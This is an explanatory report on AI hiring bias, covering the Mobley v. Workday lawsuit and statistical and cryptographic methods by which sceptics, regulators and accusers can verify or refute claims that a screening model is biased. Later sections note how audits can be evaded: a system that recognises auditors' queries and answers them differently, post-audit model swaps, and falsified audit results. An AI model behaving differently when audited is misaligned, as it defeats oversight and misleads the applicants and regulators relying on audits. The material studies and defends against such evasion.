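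That last point would carry less weight against an automated screener, since a single system may have made every decision in the records. But it is just as hard to work out which rejected applicants would otherwise have been approved. Employment law has a partial answer in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), which shifts the burden of proof to the employer but leaves the uncertainty about individual applicants. Once the government proves that an employer had a pattern of intentional discrimination, courts presume that each affected applicant was a victim unless the employer shows otherwise.

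### Mobley v. Workday

In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, filed the best-known US lawsuit over automated screening. He sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. According to HR Dive, he said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software since 2017 and had been rejected every time. Some rejections arrived immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that no person had made them.

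A hundred rejections are more informative than one, but how much more depends on how often other applicants are rejected. If each application had a 2% chance of leading to an offer, about 13% of people who sent 100 would get no offers even if the system were even-handed. The court dismissed the first version of Mobley's complaint in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace (2024), the court found that his own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity caused by a specific practice.

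He filed a new version, and Judge Rita Lin let most of it go ahead as a disparate impact claim, which doesn't require proof of intent. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025) allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join the age claim. The claim covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations", meaning that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them and either gave the employer less than a recommendation or rejected them automatically. Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period.

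Workday objected that employers use its features differently and that the applicants had different qualifications. Lin replied that the question of whether the system has a disparate impact on older applicants has the same answer for the whole group. Quoting an earlier case, she wrote that "their claims rise and fall together". The lack of a gap at some employers would not, in her view, defeat the claim if statistics could prove that one common policy had a net effect. Pooled records can support such a claim, but Lin left Workday free to argue later that its system does not work as a single policy.

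She also found that applicants can ask the court to stop the practice without showing that they would have got the job, because the injury is having to compete on unequal terms. This helps applicants challenge a system that lowers everyone's chances slightly, since nobody has to identify who lost an offer. Claims for money would still require individual proof.

At that stage Mobley needed little more than a plausible allegation, and the court did not find that the software is biased. The only immediate consequence was that other applicants would receive notice of the case.

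Getting the evidence has been difficult. On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that legal privilege protected Workday's own bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). Some of those customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the records.

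Press accounts of Lin's next ruling, on 22 June 2026, differ on the race claims. HR Dive reported that she threw out "a race-based disparate impact claim" without saying which group it concerned. The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules* said that the claim concerned Asian American applicants, and that the claims about Black applicants, women and people over 40 survived. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, which cites pages of the order, supports The Next Web's account. It reports that Lin dismissed the claim because FaithLinh Rowe, one of the plaintiffs, had added it without the court's permission. The dismissal was therefore procedural, and Lin did not rule on whether the software treats Asian Americans fairly. She also let the claims under California law and another plaintiff's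 disability claim proceed.

Plaintiffs like these now get less help from the federal government. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using the theory of disparate impact. The order did not repeal the statutes, and private plaintiffs can still sue under them.

In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them represent much larger classes of applicants, alleging bias by race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this in November and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs' expert had no data on age and gave no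 opinion on what caused any disparity.

Workday also uses a kind of control group to argue that the disputed features were not responsible for the rejections. The plaintiffs reported rejection or silence from 112 employers that had turned on one of the features, and the same from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is too coarse to reveal a difference of a few percentage points, because most applications fail everywhere and "rejection or silence" covers all of those failures. A useful comparison would need the rates at which older and younger applicants advanced at both kinds of employer.

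Workday denies that its tools make hiring decisions or consider protected traits, and says it tests them rigorously. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. As of November 2026, no court had decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

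## Whether a third party can check a claim of bias

The plaintiffs suing Workday have struggled to get the company's bias tests and applicant records. Someone who already has thousands of outputs from a screening tool may still find that an employer or a judge doesn't trust how those outputs were collected.

### What a published dataset allows

Suppose an accuser publishes a spreadsheet with 1,140 matched pairs of decisions from the invented screener. Anyone can recount the discordant pairs, recalculate the p-value, apply another definition of fairness, or check whether the accuser treated repeated runs of one résumé as independent. If the spreadsheet lists the name on each file, they can also check whether one group's names ended up on weaker applications. That flaw nearly led Vohra and Ravikiran to a false finding of racism.

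Re-analysis can't show that the screener produced these outputs, since anyone could make up 1,140 rows of decisions. It also can't show what the accuser left out, such as earlier runs of the audit that found no bias.

Someone who doubts the data can submit the files again and collect new outputs, but only if the accuser has kept a detailed record. The record should include the exact prompts, with every name and any instructions that users don't normally see, as well as the date, the model version and the sampling settings, such as the temperature. Changing the wording, the version or the settings can change the approval rates.

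The accuser also needs a plan, fixed before the first output and stored somewhere that reliably records the date. The plan should state the groups, the definition of fairness, the margin, the number of files and the rule for stopping. The record should also list every test the accuser ran, including pilots and comparisons that found nothing, because readers need that list to correct for multiple tests.

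If the model samples its answers, the sceptic's individual outputs won't all match the accuser's, but the rates should agree. One repetition can miss a real gap, so a non-significant result is weak evidence against the accuser unless its confidence interval excludes the gap the accuser reported. If the vendor has withdrawn the model, nobody can repeat the test, and readers have to decide how much to trust the accuser.

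### What a sceptic can learn without help

A sceptic who repeats an audit has to draw about as many outputs as the accuser did. Computer scientists have studied whether an untrusted helper can reduce the number needed for this kind of check. The helper, called the prover, makes a claim and may lie. The verifier, who here is the sceptic, checks the claim with limited resources.

Suppose the sceptic has one output and no helper, and has to guess which group's name was on the file. Any guessing rule can mistake a group A output for a group B output, or the reverse. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) restates the well-known result that these two error rates must add up to at least 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the two groups' outputs.

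For the invented screener, d is 0.02, so the two error rates add up to at least 98%. A sceptic who answers "group A" for every approval and "group B" for every rejection will be wrong about 44% of group A outputs and 54% of group B outputs, which adds up to that minimum. Always answering "group A", whatever the output, gives error rates of 0% and 100%, a total only two percentage points higher.

More outputs help, but how many the sceptic needs depends on how many different outputs are possible. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, worked out the cost of deciding whether two distributions over k possible outcomes are equal or at least ε apart. Up to a constant factor, it is the larger of

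k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √k/ε²

If ε is fixed and k is large, the first term is larger. The number of outcomes matters because the sceptic learns from repeats. With a million equally likely outcomes, a sceptic will typically draw more than 1,000 outputs before seeing any outcome twice, and until then has almost nothing to compare.

Free text has an enormous number of possible outcomes, compared with two for a yes-or-no decision. One way to reduce this number is to record a fixed list of yes-or-no features for each answer, such as whether it mentions leadership. The number of possible outcomes, k, still doubles with each feature added. The figures below show how fast the required sample grows, but they are not exact sample sizes.

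| Features recorded | Possible outcomes (k) | k^(2/3) | √k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 100 | 32 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 107 million | about 1 million |

The k^(2/3) column applies to a sceptic with no helper. The √k column is a lower limit for a sceptic whose helper claims that the distributions are equal. Chiesa and Gur (2017) proved the basic version of this limit in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*. In their version, the helper claims that a distribution is uniform, meaning that all k outcomes are equally likely, and gives the sceptic a written proof. However long the proof is, the sceptic still needs on the order of √k samples. Only one distribution over those outcomes is uniform, so the sceptic already knows everything an honest helper could write about it, and the proof can't replace any samples.

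Canonne and colleagues note that the limit also holds when the verifier can question the prover, and when the claim is that two unknown distributions are equal. So if a developer wants to prove that its model's answers are the same for both groups in all 40 features, the sceptic still has to draw about a million outputs, even with the developer's help.

### A guessing game that proves a difference

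The opposite claim, that two distributions are far apart, is much easier to prove. Canonne and colleagues show that a prover can convince a verifier of it, and that the number of samples the verifier needs doesn't depend on k. Their example is a company that wants to persuade a buyer that its dataset is interesting before handing it over. They don't discuss bias, so applying their protocol to a screener's outputs is an extrapolation.

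The sceptic tosses a coin and keeps the result secret. If it lands heads, the sceptic runs a file under a group A name, and if it lands tails, under a group B name. The sceptic then sends the accuser the output with the name removed, and the accuser guesses the group. They repeat this many times, and the sceptic counts the correct guesses.

If the two distributions are the same, the output contains no information about the coin. The accuser will be right half the time on average, however clever or dishonest they are. If the distributions differ, the accuser's best strategy is to guess group A whenever the output is at least as likely under group A names as under group B names. Let S be the set of all such outputs, and let P(S) and Q(S) be the probabilities that a group A output and a group B output fall in it. The chance of a correct guess is

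½ × P(S) + ½ × (1 − Q(S)) = ½ + ½ × (P(S) − Q(S)) = ½ + d/2

The last step holds because S is the set for which the two probabilities differ most. That difference is the total variation distance, so no other strategy can do better.

Suppose a model writes a paragraph about each applicant, and an accuser who has studied thousands of these paragraphs can correctly guess which of two groups an applicant belongs to 70% of the time. A sceptic can test this by drawing 40 paragraphs and asking the accuser to guess the group for each. The accuser would typically get about 28 right, and someone guessing at random would do that well less than 1% of the time. The test uses only 40 outputs, even though the number of possible paragraphs is astronomical.

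The sceptic can also set a tolerance. If the distance d is at most 0.1, nobody can guess correctly more than 55% of the time on average, so an accuser who reliably beats 55% has proved that d is greater than 0.1.

The game is no help with a small gap in yes-or-no decisions. For the invented screener, the best possible accuser is right 51% of the time. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from 50% at the 5% level, the sceptic needs about

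(1.64 + 0.84)² × 0.25/0.01² ≈ 15,400 rounds

(The 1.64 replaces the earlier 1.96 because only a success rate above 50% supports the accuser.) Comparing the two approval rates directly, also with a one-sided test, takes about 15,200 outputs. The accuser's best strategy is to say "group A" for every approval and "group B" for every rejection, which the sceptic could do alone, so the accuser adds nothing. An accuser is useful only if the difference is large but hard to find, as it may be in free text.

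Winning the game proves that the outputs differ, but a difference isn't necessarily bias. If the model writes "he" for men's names and "she" for women's, the accuser will win every round. The sceptic should therefore remove pronouns and similar clues from the paragraphs, which means deciding which differences are harmless. As in any name-swap test, the sceptic should also use many names for each group. Even with these precautions, a win doesn't show which group fares worse.

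A variant of the game by Canonne and colleagues could work on records of real applicants, where nobody can swap the names. The sceptic picks two applicants at random and tells the accuser the first applicant's group and the assessment of either the first or the second. The accuser guesses whether the group and the assessment belong to the same person. If the accuser guesses right more than half the time, that proves assessments and groups are associated, but differences in qualifications could still explain the association.

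### What the game requires of each side

The sceptic's coin tosses have to stay secret, because a vendor that can see incoming requests could read the name on each file and win every round. Chiesa and Gur show that if the verifier must reveal each random choice immediately, the number of samples multiplied by the number of bits exchanged must be at least about the number of samples it would need without help.

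Protecting the privacy of the people in the data can have a similar effect. A sceptic who uses real applicants may not want to send those applicants' assessments to an accuser. Du, Dwork and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, study verifiers who use differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect what the other side sees. They prove that when this protection is strong and the protocol has one message each way, secret random choices give the verifier no advantage. Sceptics can avoid the problem by using invented applicants.

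Canonne and colleagues assume that the prover knows both distributions completely, but a real accuser has only seen many outputs. In *Interactive proof systems for FARNESS*, Goldreich, Herman and Rothblum (2025) give a protocol for a prover who has only samples. For a fixed distance between the distributions, if the verifier uses on the order of t samples, the prover needs on the order of k/√t, for any t up to k^(2/3). With 20 features and t = 100, the accuser would need something like 100,000 outputs. The accuser may need far fewer if the difference between the distributions follows a simple pattern.

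The accuser doesn't have to explain how it makes its guesses, which might suit a company that wants to keep its methods secret. Canonne and colleagues have a version of the protocol that reveals almost nothing except that the distributions differ. Before each round, the verifier combines several samples so that distant distributions become almost perfectly distinguishable and close ones almost identical. An honest accuser's guesses are then nearly always right, so the verifier learns only the result of a coin toss it already knows. This version requires the tolerance to be smaller than the square of the true distance. If d is 0.4, for example, the tolerance must be below 0.16.

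This secrecy is a drawback in a public accusation, because people will want to know what the model does differently, not just that someone can tell the difference. The record of a game is also poor evidence for anybody who didn't take part. Two people working together could fake a record of 40 coin tosses and 28 correct guesses in a few minutes, so each new sceptic has to play the game themselves.

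### Publishing the rule instead

An accuser can solve both problems by publishing the rule behind the guesses. Suppose the model's paragraphs often seem to praise women as supportive without mentioning anything they led. The rule could count every paragraph that contains a word from a list about supportiveness and none from a list about leadership. If 30% of paragraphs under women's names fit the rule but only 12% under men's names do, a sceptic who draws about 80 fresh paragraphs for each group has an 80% chance of confirming the difference. Anyone else with access to the model can run the same test, and can read the rule to judge whether the difference matters.

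The paragraphs have to be new because the accuser may have found the rule by trying many rules on the old ones. If the accuser has already published the rule, it is the only one tested on the new paragraphs, so the sceptic doesn't need to correct for the rules tried earlier.

Accusers and sceptics can also agree in advance on a class of rules to search. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, define the distance between two distributions by whichever rule in the class separates them best:

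d_F(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(f = 1) − Q(f = 1)| for any rule f in the class F

Here f = 1 means that an output fits the rule. If F contains every possible rule, this is the total variation distance. If F is limited, a tester can detect a distance of ε with on the order of v/ε² samples, where v is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of outputs that the rules can divide in every possible way into those that fit and those that don't. A class of 20 rules has a VC dimension of at most 4, because dividing five outputs in every possible way would take 32 rules.

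The number of possible outcomes doesn't appear in this formula, so the test can handle even free text if the rules are simple. But it can miss a difference that no rule in the class detects.

Chiesa and Gur's work implies that a short rule can't always replace a large sample. They prove that the length of a written proof in bits, multiplied by the number of samples the verifier draws, must be at least about the number of samples needed without a proof. Otherwise, a verifier without help could beat that minimum by trying every possible proof of that length on one set of samples. They state this for claims that a distribution has some property, but the same reasoning covers claims that two distributions differ. If a sceptic alone would need 10,000 outputs in the worst case, a 100-bit rule can't reduce that to much below 100 outputs. The guessing game avoids this limit because the sceptic makes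 a new secret choice in every round.

### Subgroups that are hard to find

In a published claim, an accuser can also name the group that a screener disadvantages. Suppose equal numbers of younger men, older men, younger women and older women apply for a job. The screener approves 60% of the younger women and older men, but 40% of the younger men and older women. Men and women both have a 50% approval rate, as do younger and older applicants, so separate audits by sex and by age would find no difference. Once the accuser names older women, a sceptic needs to make only one comparison, between their 40% approval rate and the 53% for everyone else.

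Finding such a group without a tip is much harder. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, an auditor can define about 3.5 billion subgroups, because each attribute can be required, excluded or ignored. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, describe how Kearns and colleagues (2018) turned the search into a machine-learning problem in which a program looks for a rule that predicts somewhat better than chance, even if no rule predicts perfectly. They add that Hsu and colleagues (2024) found the search computationally hard even under simplified assumptions about applicants and subgroups.

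An accuser who has searched through many subgroups needs fresh data just as much as one who has searched through many rules. Fresh data can be hard to get if the named subgroup is rare, because an employer's new records may contain only a few such people. In an experiment, the sceptic can invent as many of them as necessary.

### Certifying that a system is fair

A developer who claims that a system is fair in general has to rule out a real difference for every rule and subgroup, while an accuser needs to find only one. An equivalence test is enough if the developer's claim covers one kind of decision and two named groups, but the amount of testing needed grows quickly when the claim covers free text or every subgroup.

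A prover with limited data may not be much help. In *Proving Natural Distribution Properties is Harder than Testing Them*, Herman and Rothblum prove that, for several natural properties, a verifier can use fewer samples than it would need to test without help only if the prover uses at least as many as it takes to learn the whole distribution.

A third party with more access to the system can check a claim with fewer samples. In *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025), the verifier can ask for samples from a chosen part of the distribution. According to Du and colleagues, this kind of access can reduce the number of samples from about √k to a power of the logarithm of k. A tester who can write the opening words of a model's answer and let the model continue has a limited form of this access.

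*How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2024) relies on cryptography instead. Its proofs are convincing as long as the prover can't find two files with the same hash (a short digital fingerprint). A prover with unlimited computing power could cheat, but a real company probably couldn't.

#### Audits that choose their questions

Regulators may need fewer queries if they choose them carefully. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider a regulator who wants to estimate the difference in approval rates between two groups to within ε and can query the company's classifier. The regulator knows how applicants are distributed and what family of models the classifier belongs to, but not which model in that family it is. Querying random applicants takes on the order of 1/ε² queries.

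A regulator may need far fewer queries if it chooses each one based on the earlier answers. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose credit score is above a cutoff, and the regulator doesn't know the cutoff. Each query about a score in the middle of the remaining range rules out half of the remaining cutoffs. Ten queries narrow the cutoff to about a thousandth of the original range, and the regulator can then calculate both groups' approval rates from the distribution of scores.

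The company could still change its model after the audit. Yan and Zhang assume that the new model belongs to the same family and gives the same answers to the audit's queries, since otherwise the regulator could catch the change by repeating them. Random queries do little to prevent such changes. In one of their examples, the regulator happens to query half the members of one group, and the company later changes its decisions about the other half. This can shift the gap by up to 50 percentage points without contradicting any answer in the audit. In the credit score example, the company can barely change the gap, because the new cutoff has to lie in the same narrow range.

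Yan and Zhang's algorithm applies the same idea to other families of models. It starts with all the models in the family and removes those that contradict the answers so far. It chooses each query by considering the least helpful answers the company could give, and stops when the remaining models have nearly the same gap between groups. No method without random choices needs fewer queries in the worst case. The calculation is impractical for large families, so they also offer a faster version that chooses queries partly at random and needs somewhat more of them.

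This approach would be hard to use on language models. The regulator would have to know which family of models the vendor might choose from, and a model that samples its answers can contradict an earlier answer without having changed. None of these methods helps if a firm recognises an auditor's queries and answers them differently from users' queries.

#### Updates and concealment

Companies also have good reasons to update their models. Ajarra and Basu think Yan and Zhang's condition is too strict, because the answers to the audit's queries nearly determine the whole model, and a company that has to keep all of them can hardly improve anything. In their approach, the company tells the auditor what class of models it may switch to. The auditor then estimates the current gap and looks for models in that class with the same gap. A weak audit finds one such model, and a strong audit finds all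 of them. Ajarra and Basu prove that both kinds of audit are possible for any finite class but not for every infinite one. The guarantee also depends on the company describing its plans honestly.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents an audit method that accounts for a company trying to hide its bias. The auditor asks for comparisons between people from different groups, and the company may falsify some of the results once it sees that the auditor's estimate looks bad. The method still works if the company falsifies each result with a probability below one half, though it needs more queries. It also reveals less about the model than an audit that reconstructs it, which matters to companies worried about competitors copying their models. Ajarra and Basu conclude that there is a trade-off between keeping a model confidential and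 auditing it reliably.

#### Proofs about a secret model

Cryptographic fairness proofs are meant to reduce that conflict. In FairProof, a 2024 system for neural networks, a company first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The commitment hides the weights but prevents the company from changing them unnoticed. The company can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it calculated a fairness certificate correctly from those weights, without revealing them. It can also prove that a decision about a customer came from the same weights, so it can't pass the audit with one model and use another for customers.

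FairProof's certificates concern individual fairness. Each one gives a customer the range of similar people for whom the model's decision is guaranteed to stay the same, but not the difference in approval rates between groups. A company could in principle prove a statement about approval rates in the same way, for a fixed set of applicants. The sceptic would still have to accept that those applicants resemble the people who actually apply, which cryptography can't prove.
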